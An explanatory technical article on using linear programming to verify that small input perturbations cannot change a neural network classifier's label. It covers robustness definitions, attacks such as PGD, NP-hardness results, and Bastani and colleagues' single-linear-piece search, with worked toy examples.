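# Linear programming for verifying that small input changes cannot alter a neural network's classification

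## Classifiers, small perturbations and linear programs

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, including untested ones. The most studied requirement is that a small change to an input should not alter the label the network assigns to it. Image classifiers violate this requirement rather easily. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph that a network labels "automobile" next to a slightly altered copy that the same network labels "truck".

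Linear programming, which finds the lowest or highest value of a linear function under linear constraints, is one of the main tools for proving that small input changes cannot alter a network's classification. In *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2019) use a linear programming solver to compute a limit on how close any allowed input can come to receiving a different label. If that limit falls short of the point where the label would change, no allowed change alters the label.

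Researchers in the field have held a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task, which consists of a classifier for handwritten digits, one image, a limit on the size of the change, and a time limit.

### From input to label

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each layer takes the vector $x^{(l)}$ that the previous layer produced, applies an affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector), and then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation, to every entry of the result:

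$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \sigma(z^{(l)}).$$

Each position in a layer is a neuron, and the entry of $z^{(l)}$ at that position is the neuron's pre-activation. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$ and biases $b^{(l)}$, which verification then treats as constants.

All the difficulty comes from the activations. Without them the layers would collapse into a single affine map, and checking a box of inputs would be a matter of arithmetic. Two activations matter most here:

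- ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is $\max(0, z)$. It consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero.
- The sigmoid is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has no straight piece at all.

The last layer produces a score, also called a logit, for each label. The network's classification is the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the assigned label minus the score of a competing label, so a negative margin means that the competing label has the higher score. Lin and colleagues require the highest score to be unique, which rules out a margin of zero.

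Papers differ on whether an activation follows the last affine map. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) omits it, while Lin and colleagues apply a sigmoid there too. The sigmoid is increasing, so it changes the size of a margin but never its sign.

A network small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. It has one input $x$, two ReLU neurons and two labels, A and B:

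$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

$$\text{score A} = c + 2h_2, \qquad \text{score B} = h_1,$$

$$\text{margin of A over B} = c - h_1 + 2h_2.$$

Both neurons output zero at $x = 0$, so the positive constant $c$ makes A the label there. Changing $c$ shifts the margin by the same amount at every input, so the same network can illustrate either a comfortably robust classifier or one that narrowly fails to be robust.

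When $c = 0.6$ and $x = 0.8$, the pre-activations are $0.8$ and $0.3$. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Score A is $0.6 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, score B is $0.8$, the margin is $0.4$, and the label is A. Computing the scores of one input in this way is called a forward pass, and it determines the label only at $x = 0.8$.

### Local robustness

The perturbation region is the set of inputs that can be reached from an original input $x_0$ by an allowed change. Usually it is a box in which each coordinate may differ from its original value by at most $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The box contains exactly the inputs whose $\ell_\infty$ distance from $x_0$, the largest change in any single coordinate, is at most $\varepsilon$. For an image, every pixel may become a little lighter or darker. Bastani and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 20$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.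 For the small network, $x_0 = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which gives the interval $[-1, 1]$.

A network is locally robust at $x_0$ if every input in the perturbation region receives the same label:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{label}(x) = \mathrm{label}(x_0).$$

An adversarial example is an input in the box that receives a different label from the original input. Local robustness means that no such input exists. The assigned label must therefore have a positive score margin over every other label at every point in the box, which is true exactly when the smallest of these margins is positive.

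One can also leave $\varepsilon$ open and look for the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest input with a different label. This distance is the minimal perturbation. Bastani and colleagues define it, under the name pointwise robustness, as

$$\rho(f, x_0) = \inf\{\varepsilon \ge 0 \mid f \text{ is not robust at } x_0 \text{ with radius } \varepsilon\}.$$

An adversarial example at distance $d$ shows that $\rho$ is at most $d$, while a proof of local robustness at radius $\varepsilon$ shows that $\rho$ is at least $\varepsilon$. The certified radius is the largest radius for which a verifier finds a proof. It can be well below $\rho$ if the verifier is weak.

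### Verifiers, attacks and why a failed attack proves nothing

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and returns one of three answers. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) writes them as 1 for "robustness proved", −1 for "adversarial example found" and 0 for "inconclusive". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a case that is not robust, and complete if it settles every case given enough time.

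Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned 0 would be sound. Completeness is much harder, and Salman and colleagues describe exact verifiers as running in exponential time. Most practical work therefore keeps soundness and accepts some inconclusive answers. The competition's scoring also favors an inconclusive answer over a wrong one. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

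An attack only searches for adversarial examples, and it needs less computation than a verifier. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the box, computes which small change would most lower the assigned label's score relative to the others, takes a step in that direction, moves back into the box if necessary, and repeats. After a set number of steps, it can restart from another random point.

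A successful attack proves that a small change can alter the classification, because anyone can run the network on the input it found and see the wrong label. A failed attack shows only that the search found no adversarial example from its starting points. The network's margin can have many local minima, and a search that always decreases the margin can end at one where the label is still correct.

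In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks, each with ten planted adversarial examples meant to be hard for attacks to find. One part of the training objective pushed the network towards the wrong label at the planted points, but only by a narrow margin. The other part trained it to resist adversarial examples that an attack found during training. After training, they ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted points.

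Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the planted points lie from the nearest correctly labelled input. The average distance was about 0.00026 in one network with a box of radius 0.5, and about 0.00073 in another with a box of radius 0.2. The pockets of wrong labels are tiny, which is presumably why so many searches missed them. These networks were deliberately built to be adversarial, so the result can't be used to estimate how often attacks miss something in an ordinary network. But it shows that a box can contain an adversarial example even when a very long search finds none.

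Bastani and colleagues found a related problem in networks that nobody had designed to hide anything. They retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples from one attack algorithm. The new network was more robust than the old one when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with a second one. It had in effect overfitted to the first attack. The number of failed attacks depends on the attack as well as the network. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every point in the box.

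### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness requires the network's label to stay the same, but not to be correct. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the network's output at nearby inputs with its own output at $x_0$, so a network that labels a handwritten 7 as a 1 throughout the box counts as robust there. Zhou and colleagues use the true label instead, so this network would not count as robust.

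Even when the true label at $x_0$ is used, a second problem remains, because the right answer may change inside the box. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a digit classifier with a certificate at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ for 87% of the test images, meaning that no change within the box could move its label away from the correct digit. They then altered images within the box to try to make people see a different digit. The network agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure, but on only 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance.

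The certificates were valid, but the box was so large that giving every image in it the same label was no longer correct. A smaller radius helps considerably. Altering images by hand changed the label people gave for 88% of images at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and for 26% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. A better measure of distance would help more, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that fully matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Someone still has to choose $\varepsilon$, and a verifier cannot check whether that choice is appropriate.

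A certificate is also limited to one input and one region. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that no useful classifier on real-valued inputs can be globally robust, meaning locally robust at every possible input. For any positive $\varepsilon$, a path between two inputs with different labels can be divided into steps shorter than $\varepsilon$. The label must change across at least one of these steps, so the classifier is not locally robust at either end of that step.

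Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. That is right if certification means a guarantee at every input, because a classifier has to change its label somewhere. The conclusion seems too strong for certificates at particular inputs, since the practical question is whether the label changes close to the inputs that people care about. Bastani and colleagues measure how often this happens with adversarial frequency, the probability that an input drawn from the data can be misclassified after a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$. It is estimated by checking each input in a test set, so the result is a statistical statement about inputs of the same kind.

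### Linear programs

A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function of some variables, where the variables must satisfy linear equalities and inequalities. Here is one with two variables:

$$\text{minimise } 6 - u - 2v \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le u \le 4, \quad 0 \le v \le 3, \quad u + v \le 5.$$

The constraints cut out a five-sided polygon in the plane. The points where $6 - u - 2v$ has a given value form a straight line, and lowering the value slides this line across the polygon. The last place where the line still touches the polygon is a corner, or else a whole edge together with its two corners. It is therefore enough to look at corners:

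| Corner $(u, v)$ | Value of $6 - u - 2v$ |
|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 6 |
| $(4, 0)$ | 2 |
| $(4, 1)$ | 0 |
| $(2, 3)$ | −2 |
| $(0, 3)$ | 0 |

The minimum is $-2$, at $(2, 3)$. Adding the constraints $u + v \le 5$ and $v \le 3$ also confirms this, because the result, $u + 2v \le 8$, means that $6 - u - 2v$ is at least $-2$ everywhere in the polygon.

With thousands of variables, there are too many corners for a solver to list. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a neighbouring corner with a lower value until there is none. In the example, it could go from $(0,0)$ to $(0,3)$ to $(2,3)$ and stop there, because both neighbours of $(2,3)$ have the higher value 0.

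The search can safely stop at a corner with no lower neighbour because the allowed set is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two allowed points stays inside the set. If some distant point had a lower value than the current corner, the value would fall along the segment towards it, and some neighbouring corner would also be lower. A downhill search on a linear program therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global minimum, as PGD can on a network.

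The simplex method is fast in practice, although it takes exponentially many steps on some contrived problems. Interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the allowed set, are guaranteed to run in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A linear program with a few variables for every neuron of a sizeable network can therefore feasibly be solved.

Most of a verification problem can be written directly as a linear program. The box is a list of inequalities such as $-1 \le x \le 1$, each affine map is a set of linear equalities, and a margin is a linear function of the last layer's values. The exception is the activations. The points $(z, h) = (-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both satisfy $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, but their midpoint $(0, 0.5)$ does not, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. The allowed set is therefore not convex, and the constraint cannot be given to an LP solver directly. Lin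 and colleagues relax the constraint by replacing each activation with linear inequalities that its true values always satisfy, though these also admit some values that the network can never produce.

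## The most suspicious point as an optimisation problem

A box around an input contains far too many points to test one by one, but it is enough to check the point where the assigned label is weakest. If that point keeps the label, so does every other point in the box. Lin and colleagues call it the most suspicious point and formulate the search for it as an optimisation problem.

Suppose there are $K$ labels. Let $\ell$ be the label that the network assigns to the original input $x_0$, and write $s_j(x)$ for the score of label $j$ at $x$. The smallest margin at $x$ compares the assigned label with its closest competitor:

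$$m(x) = \min_{j \neq \ell}\,\bigl(s_\ell(x) - s_j(x)\bigr).$$

The most suspicious point is the $x$ in the box with the lowest $m(x)$. With the network's layers written as constraints, the problem is

$$p^* = \min\; \min_{j \neq \ell}\,(s_\ell - s_j) \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$\|x^{(0)} - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \sigma(z^{(l)}) \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

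where the scores are the values of the last layer. There is a variable for every neuron, but only the input is actually free. Once $x^{(0)}$ has a value, the equations force every other variable to take the value that a forward pass would compute.

In the small network with $x_0 = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, label A has only one competitor, so $m(x)$ is just the margin of A over B. It has three straight pieces:

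| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1 \le x \le 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $c$ |
| $0 \le x \le 0.5$ | $x$ | $0$ | $c - x$ |
| $0.5 \le x \le 1$ | $x$ | $x - 0.5$ | $c - 1 + x$ |

The margin stays at $c$ until $x = 0$, falls to $c - 0.5$ at $x = 0.5$, and rises back to $c$ at $x = 1$. The exact minimum is therefore $c - 0.5$, at the most suspicious point $x = 0.5$. When $c = 0.6$, the minimum is $0.1$, so every input in the box has label A. When $c = 0.4$, the minimum is $-0.1$, because score A is $0.4$ and score B is $0.5$ at $x = 0.5$. That point is an adversarial example, as is every other $x$ strictly between $0.4$ and $0.6$.

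Even here, a downhill search can fail. The margin is flat to the left of zero, so if PGD starts there, for example at $x = -0.3$, it has no slope to follow and doesn't move. This happens for half of the starting points in the box.

### A positive minimum is equivalent to robustness

In Theorem 1, Lin and colleagues state that the network is robust on the region exactly when $p^* > 0$. Their two-sentence proof relies on the following facts.

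- Each input in the box satisfies the constraints with exactly one set of neuron values, the ones from its own forward pass. So $p^*$ is the minimum of $m(x)$ over the box, with no real network behaviour left out and no impossible behaviour let in.
- An input $x$ has label $\ell$ exactly when $s_\ell(x)$ is higher than every other score, which is the same as $m(x) > 0$.
- Some point $x^*$ in the box attains the minimum, because $m$ is continuous and the box is closed and bounded.

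If $p^* > 0$, then $m(x) \ge p^* > 0$ for every $x$ in the box, so every input in the box has label $\ell$ and the network is robust. Conversely, suppose the network is robust. Since $x_0$ is in the box and has label $\ell$, every other input in the box also has label $\ell$. So $m(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in the box, including $x^*$, and therefore $p^* = m(x^*) > 0$.

The reference label $\ell$ does not have to come from $x_0$. Lin and colleagues take it from a random point of the region, and the proof still works because a robust region has only one label. If the region is not robust, the choice of $\ell$ can change the size of the minimum but can't make it positive. With $c = 0.4$, the label at $x = 0$ is A, which gives a minimum of $-0.1$. The label at $x = 0.5$ is B, and the margin of B over A has a minimum of $-0.4$. Both minima are negative, so either choice shows that the region is not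 robust. If $\ell$ is set to the true label, a positive minimum proves that the network's label is both constant and correct throughout the box.

The inequality is strict because of ties. With $c = 0.5$, both scores are $0.5$ at $x = 0.5$ and the minimum is exactly zero. Lin and colleagues require a unique highest score, so this input has no label and the network is not robust. Software usually breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the label listed first, and under that rule the network would output A everywhere in the box. A positive minimum proves robustness under any of these conventions, but whether a zero minimum does depends on the convention.

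The region also has to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. Suppose $c = 0.5$ again, but the region is $0 \le x < 0.5$. The margin $0.5 - x is positive throughout this region, so every input has label A. But the margin gets arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, so it has no minimum, and a solver that reported the limit would return zero even though the region is robust. If the region also includes $x = 0.5$, the margin reaches zero at that tie, so the region is no longer robust and zero is the correct result.

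### One problem for each competing label

The objective contains a minimum over labels, so it is only piecewise linear in the scores, and an LP solver needs a linear objective. Fortunately the order of two minimisations makes no difference:

$$p^* = \min_{x}\,\min_{j \neq \ell}\,\bigl(s_\ell(x) - s_j(x)\bigr) = \min_{j \neq \ell}\, p_j^*, \qquad p_j^* = \min_{x}\,\bigl(s_\ell(x) - s_j(x)\bigr).$$

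A verifier can therefore solve $K - 1$ problems, one for each competing label, and take the lowest minimum. Salman and colleagues set up their problem this way. If the last layer is an affine map with weight rows $W_j$ and biases $b_j$, the objective for label $j$ is $(W_\ell - W_j)\,x^{(L)} + b_\ell - b_j$, where $x^{(L)}$ is the output of the last hidden layer. The network is robust if all $K - 1$ minima are positive. If the verifier finds a negative minimum, the network is not robust, and it can skip the remaining problems.

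Lin and colleagues use datasets with 10, 43 and 101 labels, which would require 9, 42 and 100 problems per image if each alternative label had its own. They instead put all the labels into a single linear program with an auxiliary variable. As printed, however, that program also maximises over the inputs, so it finds the point where the smallest margin is highest. Solving the $K - 1$ minimisations separately avoids this.

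A verifier can also drop the sigmoid on the network's last layer. Because the sigmoid is increasing, dropping it doesn't change the sign of any margin, so it doesn't change whether the minimum is positive. Working with the logits instead removes $K$ nonlinear constraints that the verifier would otherwise have to approximate.

However, dropping the sigmoid can change which point is most suspicious. Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 4 at one input, and 0.5 and 0 at another. The margins are 1 and 0.5, so the second input is more suspicious. After a sigmoid, the margins are about 0.011 and 0.122, so the first input is more suspicious. The verdict is the same with or without the sigmoid, but it makes little sense to compare the size of a minimum computed with it to one computed without it.

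### Fixed radius and minimal perturbation

The problem above fixes the radius and asks how low the margin can go. The alternative is to compute the minimal perturbation, which swaps the objective with one of the constraints. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEVIS*, minimise the distance from a given centre to an input that violates a required output condition. In terms of margins, their program is

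$$\text{minimise } \|x - x_0\| \quad \text{subject to the network equations and} \quad s_\ell(x) - s_j(x) \le 0.$$

With more than one competing label, the minimal perturbation $\rho$ is the shortest of the $K - 1$ distances.

For the small network with $c = 0.4$, the minimal perturbation from $x_0 = 0$ is $0.4$. The two scores tie at $x = 0.4$, and inputs just beyond it have label B. With $c = 0.6$, the margin is at least $0.1$ on $[-1, 1]$, equals $0.6$ for $x < -1$, and increases with $x$ for $x > 1$. No input satisfies the constraint, so there is no adversarial example at any distance and $\rho$ is infinite.

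Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies every margin by ten, including $p^*$, but changes no labels, so $\rho$ stays the same. $\rho$ is therefore better for comparing networks, while the sign of $p^*$ is enough to determine whether the classification can change within a particular radius.

A verifier that only handles fixed radii can still find $\rho$ to any desired precision. Write $p^*(\varepsilon)$ for the minimum at radius $\varepsilon$. A larger box contains all the smaller ones, so $p^*(\varepsilon)$ can never rise as $\varepsilon$ grows. It is positive at every radius below $\rho$ and at no other. Binary search makes use of this. It keeps one radius where the network is robust and a larger one where it is not, tests the midpoint, and replaces one of the two ends according to the answer. With $c = 0.4$, $p^*(\varepsilon)$ equals $0.4 - \varepsilon$ up to $\varepsilon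 = 0.5$ and $-0.1$ after that, so a search between 0 and 1 begins like this:

| Radius tested | Minimum margin | $\rho$ lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | −0.0375 | 0.375 and 0.4375 |

Each test halves the interval, so ten tests shrink it from 1 to less than 0.001.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran an exact verifier for ReLU networks on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU neurons. They tested five inputs at five radii between 0.01 and 0.1. At one input the verifier found adversarial examples at 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025, so the minimal perturbation lies between those two values. At another it proved robustness at all five radii, which gives only a lower bound of 0.1 on the minimal perturbation. For that input, the proof took 6 seconds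 at 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

Binary search is less reliable with an incomplete verifier, which can fail at a radius because the network is not robust there or because the verifier's approximation is too coarse. In the second case, it may still succeed at a larger radius. For instance, a verifier that switches approximations as the box grows might prove robustness at 0.03 but return "inconclusive" at 0.02. Binary search could then miss the largest radius the verifier can certify.

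It cannot produce a false certificate, though. A proof at radius 0.03 covers every input in that box, including those in the box of radius 0.02, whatever the verifier returned at 0.02. Each certified radius is a valid lower bound on $\rho$, regardless of the results at other radii. An upper bound on $\rho$ requires an adversarial example, so an inconclusive answer does not provide one.

### Why the exact problem is hard

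Katz and colleagues state that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a region produces an output that meets given linear constraints. Here, the constraint is that a competing label scores at least as high as the assigned one. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

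A network is robust when the answer to this question is "no". *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) therefore describes verification as coNP-hard, where coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is not robust, but unless NP = coNP, some robust networks have no comparably short proof of robustness.

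The hardness proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. A 3-SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "$X_1$ or $X_2$ or not $X_3$", each with three different variables. The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, construct a network with one hidden layer and one input in $[0, 1]$ for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its output is

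$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses } C} \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - v_C(x)\bigr),$$

where $v_C(x)$ adds up $x_i$ for each plain variable in the clause and $1 - x_i$ for each negated one. Two ReLU neurons compute each absolute value.

Each term of the first sum is at most $\tfrac12$, and equals $\tfrac12$ only if $x_i$ is 0 or 1. When every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, a true clause subtracts nothing and a false clause subtracts 1. So $y$ can reach $n/2$ if and only if the formula is satisfiable. If the example clause is the whole formula, the assignment $(0, 0, 1)$ makes it false and gives $y = 1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, while $(1, 0, 1)$ makes it true and gives $y = 1.5$.

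This becomes a question about local robustness for a classifier whose score for label A is always $n/2$ and whose score for label B is $y$. At the centre of the box, where every $x_i$ is $\tfrac12$, $y$ is zero and the label is A. The box of radius $\tfrac12$ around this centre is exactly the set of allowed inputs. The lowest margin in the box is zero if the formula is satisfiable and positive if it is not, so the classifier is robust at the centre exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast exact verifier could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

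The zero margin is a tie, but the argument does not depend on how ties are treated. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding any input to 0s and 1s leaves at least one clause false. Moving a variable by $\delta$ away from its rounded value reduces that clause's penalty by at most $\delta$ and adds $\delta$ to the first sum, so the margin is never below 1. Adding $\tfrac12$ to score B therefore turns the tie into a clear misclassification and leaves the unsatisfiable case robust.

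Because of the gap between 0 and 1, computing the lowest margin to within, say, 0.4 would also be enough to solve 3-SAT. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a similar result about approximating the worst-case output of ReLU networks that are only four neurons wide and run repeatedly on their own output.

Katz and colleagues' theorem is correct, but their proof has an error. Their construction needed every input to be close to 0 or 1, and they added a small subnetwork to enforce this. Sälzer and Lange point out that the subnetwork accepts every value between 0 and 1. With all inputs at $\tfrac12$, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, which is enough for the clause to count as true, so every formula would look satisfiable. The absolute values in the corrected network prevent this.

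Froese and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input region that contains an open set, so the hardness does not come from the choice of region. A little random noise in the network's parameters does not remove the hardness either, although random noise does destroy the inputs that make the simplex method slow. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias, and shows that no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network unless fast randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP. The starting network is still a worst case, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

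A verifier could also approximate the minimal perturbation. If it certifies radius $r$ and the true value is $\rho$, the ratio $\rho / r$ measures how far the certified radius falls short. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ for every ReLU network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. Since $\ln n$ has no upper limit, this also rules out guaranteeing any fixed ratio. Their proof translates the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element, into a verification problem.

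The theorem concerns $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, so it doesn't directly cover the $\ell_\infty$ boxes used here. It also applies to the worst network of each size, not to every network. On small networks, the fast method that Weng and colleagues propose in the same paper certified radii within a factor of two or three of the exact $\ell_\infty$ value.

The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. Each has two linear pieces, and once we choose a piece for every neuron, the network is affine and the problem becomes a linear program. Sälzer and Lange use this to repair another gap in the original proof, in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the easily checked proof of a "yes" answer, without showing that some suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange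 instead use the list of chosen pieces, which is always short. If the resulting linear program has a solution, it has one of polynomial size.

Sigmoid networks, which Lin and colleagues verify, have no straight pieces to list, so this argument does not apply to them, but they are not easier to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* extends its hardness results to common smooth activations in networks six neurons wide, for a version of the problem that allows small numerical errors.

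Trying every list of pieces solves the exact problem for ReLU networks, in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. The small network has two neurons and so four lists. One is impossible, because $x - 0.5$ cannot be positive while $x$ is negative, and the other three correspond to the three rows of the margin table. The collision-avoidance network has 300 neurons and so $2^{300}$ lists, about $10^{90}$.

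## Searching for the nearest misclassified input within one linear piece

A network with 300 neurons has too many possible lists of on and off neurons to try them all, but trying one list takes only one linear program. The natural choice is the list that the original input $x_0$ produces. The network is affine on the inputs that share this list, and Bastani and colleagues search only those inputs for the nearest one with a different label.

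These inputs form a linear piece. Each neuron contributes one inequality, which requires its pre-activation to be at least zero if the neuron is on at $x_0$ and at most zero if it is off. The earlier layers are affine on the piece, so each inequality is linear in the input, which makes the piece a convex polyhedron. The small network has three pieces, one for each row of its margin table.

### The linear program

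Let $k$ be the label that the search is trying to reach. The program has a variable for every neuron, as before, plus one extra variable $t$ for the distance:

$$\text{minimise } t \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$-t \le x^{(0)}_i - x_{0,i} \le t \quad \text{for every input coordinate } i,$$

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)} \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

$$z^{(l)}_j \ge 0, \quad x^{(l+1)}_j = z^{(l)}_j \quad \text{for every neuron that is on at } x_0,$$

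$$z^{(l)}_j \le 0, \quad x^{(l+1)}_j = 0 \quad \text{for every neuron that is off at } x_0,$$

$$s_k \ge s_j \quad \text{for every other label } j.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ distance is a maximum of absolute values, which is not linear. The variable $t$ gets around this. The first constraint makes $t$ at least as large as the change in every coordinate, and minimising pushes it down until it equals the largest change. (Anyone implementing this from the paper should note that its restricted ReLU constraints have the two equalities swapped. The either-or constraint printed just above them is right.)

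Let $c = 0.4$ and $x_0 = 0.1$. Only the first neuron is on at $x_0$, so the program sets $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 0$ and requires $0 \le x \le 0.5$. Within this range, score B is at least score A when $x \ge 0.4$. The program therefore returns $x = 0.4$ and $t = 0.3$. The true minimal perturbation from $x_0$ is also $0.3$.

At $x_0 = -0.2$, both neurons are off. Score A is $0.4$ and score B is $0$ throughout this linear piece, so no input in the piece satisfies the last constraint and the program is infeasible. But inputs just above $0.4$ have label B, so adversarial examples exist just beyond distance $0.6$ from $x_0$.

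Bastani and colleagues solve the program only for the label with the second-highest score at $x_0$, not for every competing label. This takes less computation, but it can miss a closer input that the network assigns to a third label.

Leaving out most inequalities at first also saves time. The solver minimises the distance subject only to the equalities, checks which inequalities the solution violates, adds those, and solves again. When a solution violates none, it is optimal for the full program, because leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum. Suppose $c = 0.6$ and $x_0 = 0.1$. The first solution is $x_0$ itself, which violates the label constraint. Adding that constraint moves the solution to $x = 0.6$, which is outside the piece. Adding $x \le 0.5$ makes the program infeasible, so the search ends.

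Many of the inequalities are redundant. In a two-dimensional illustration with eight hidden neurons, six of the eight inequalities hold automatically once the other two do. On a digit classifier, adding constraints only when a solution violates them cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

### A restriction gives upper bounds

Bastani and colleagues call this program a convex restriction, meaning that it searches only some of the network's real behaviours, whereas a relaxation adds impossible ones. Every point it searches satisfies the network's true equations, so a forward pass on the solution gives the same scores as the linear program. Searching fewer points can't give a lower minimum, so $t$ is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation $\rho$. It may be too high, because a neighbouring piece may contain a closer adversarial example.

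The solution may be only a tie, like the one at $x = 0.5$ when $c = 0.5$, rather than a misclassification. It also usually has to be rounded, because pixel values are integers, and rounding can undo a misclassification. When generating images for retraining, Bastani and colleagues therefore required the target label's score to lead by 3.0.

If the program is infeasible, no input in the piece has the target label, but inputs elsewhere in the box still might, as the search from $-0.2$ shows.

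### Experiments on digits and photographs

Bastani and colleagues compared their program with L-BFGS-B, a general optimiser that earlier work had used to find adversarial examples. It minimises a sum of two terms, one for how far the network is from giving the target label and one for the size of the change. Both methods aimed for the second-highest label, on a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on the MNIST digits. They also retrained the network for two rounds on adversarial examples from each method. The two right-hand columns give the adversarial frequency at $\varepsilon = 20$ that each method measured:

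| Network | Test accuracy | Measured by L-BFGS-B | Measured by LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS-B examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on LP examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Both methods count only the adversarial examples they find, so neither can overstate the true frequency, and the higher figure is more accurate. On the original network, the linear program found more than five times as many as the other method. A third attack, which takes a single step of size 20 in the direction of the gradient's signs, found one adversarial example among 10,000 test images.

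The table also shows the overfitting. Retraining on L-BFGS-B examples lowered the frequency by a quarter as measured by L-BFGS-B, but hardly at all as measured by the linear program. The two methods also rank the two retrained networks' robustness in opposite order. Retraining on LP examples lowered both measurements, which is better evidence of a real improvement. But the linear program is still only an attack, so some of the fall in its measurement from 7.15% to 5.03% may also be overfitting.

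The method also worked on a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, taking 10 to 15 seconds per image. It found adversarial examples for 61.5% of the test images, at an average distance of 2.82 on the 0–255 pixel scale, far below the limit of 20. One round of retraining lowered the percentage only to 59.6%. Restricting the search to one linear piece does not weaken the evidence that the network lacks robustness, since searching more pieces could only have raised the percentage.

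### From one piece to its neighbours

One piece can also give a lower bound on $\rho$. If the nearest side of the piece is at distance $d$ and the label does not change within that distance, then $\rho$ is at least $d$. From $x_0 = 0.1$ with $c = 0.4$, the nearest side is $x = 0$ and the label changes at $x = 0.4$, so $\rho$ lies between $0.1$ and $0.3$. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) narrows this gap by crossing the nearest side and repeating the search in the next piece, for at most five neighbouring pieces.

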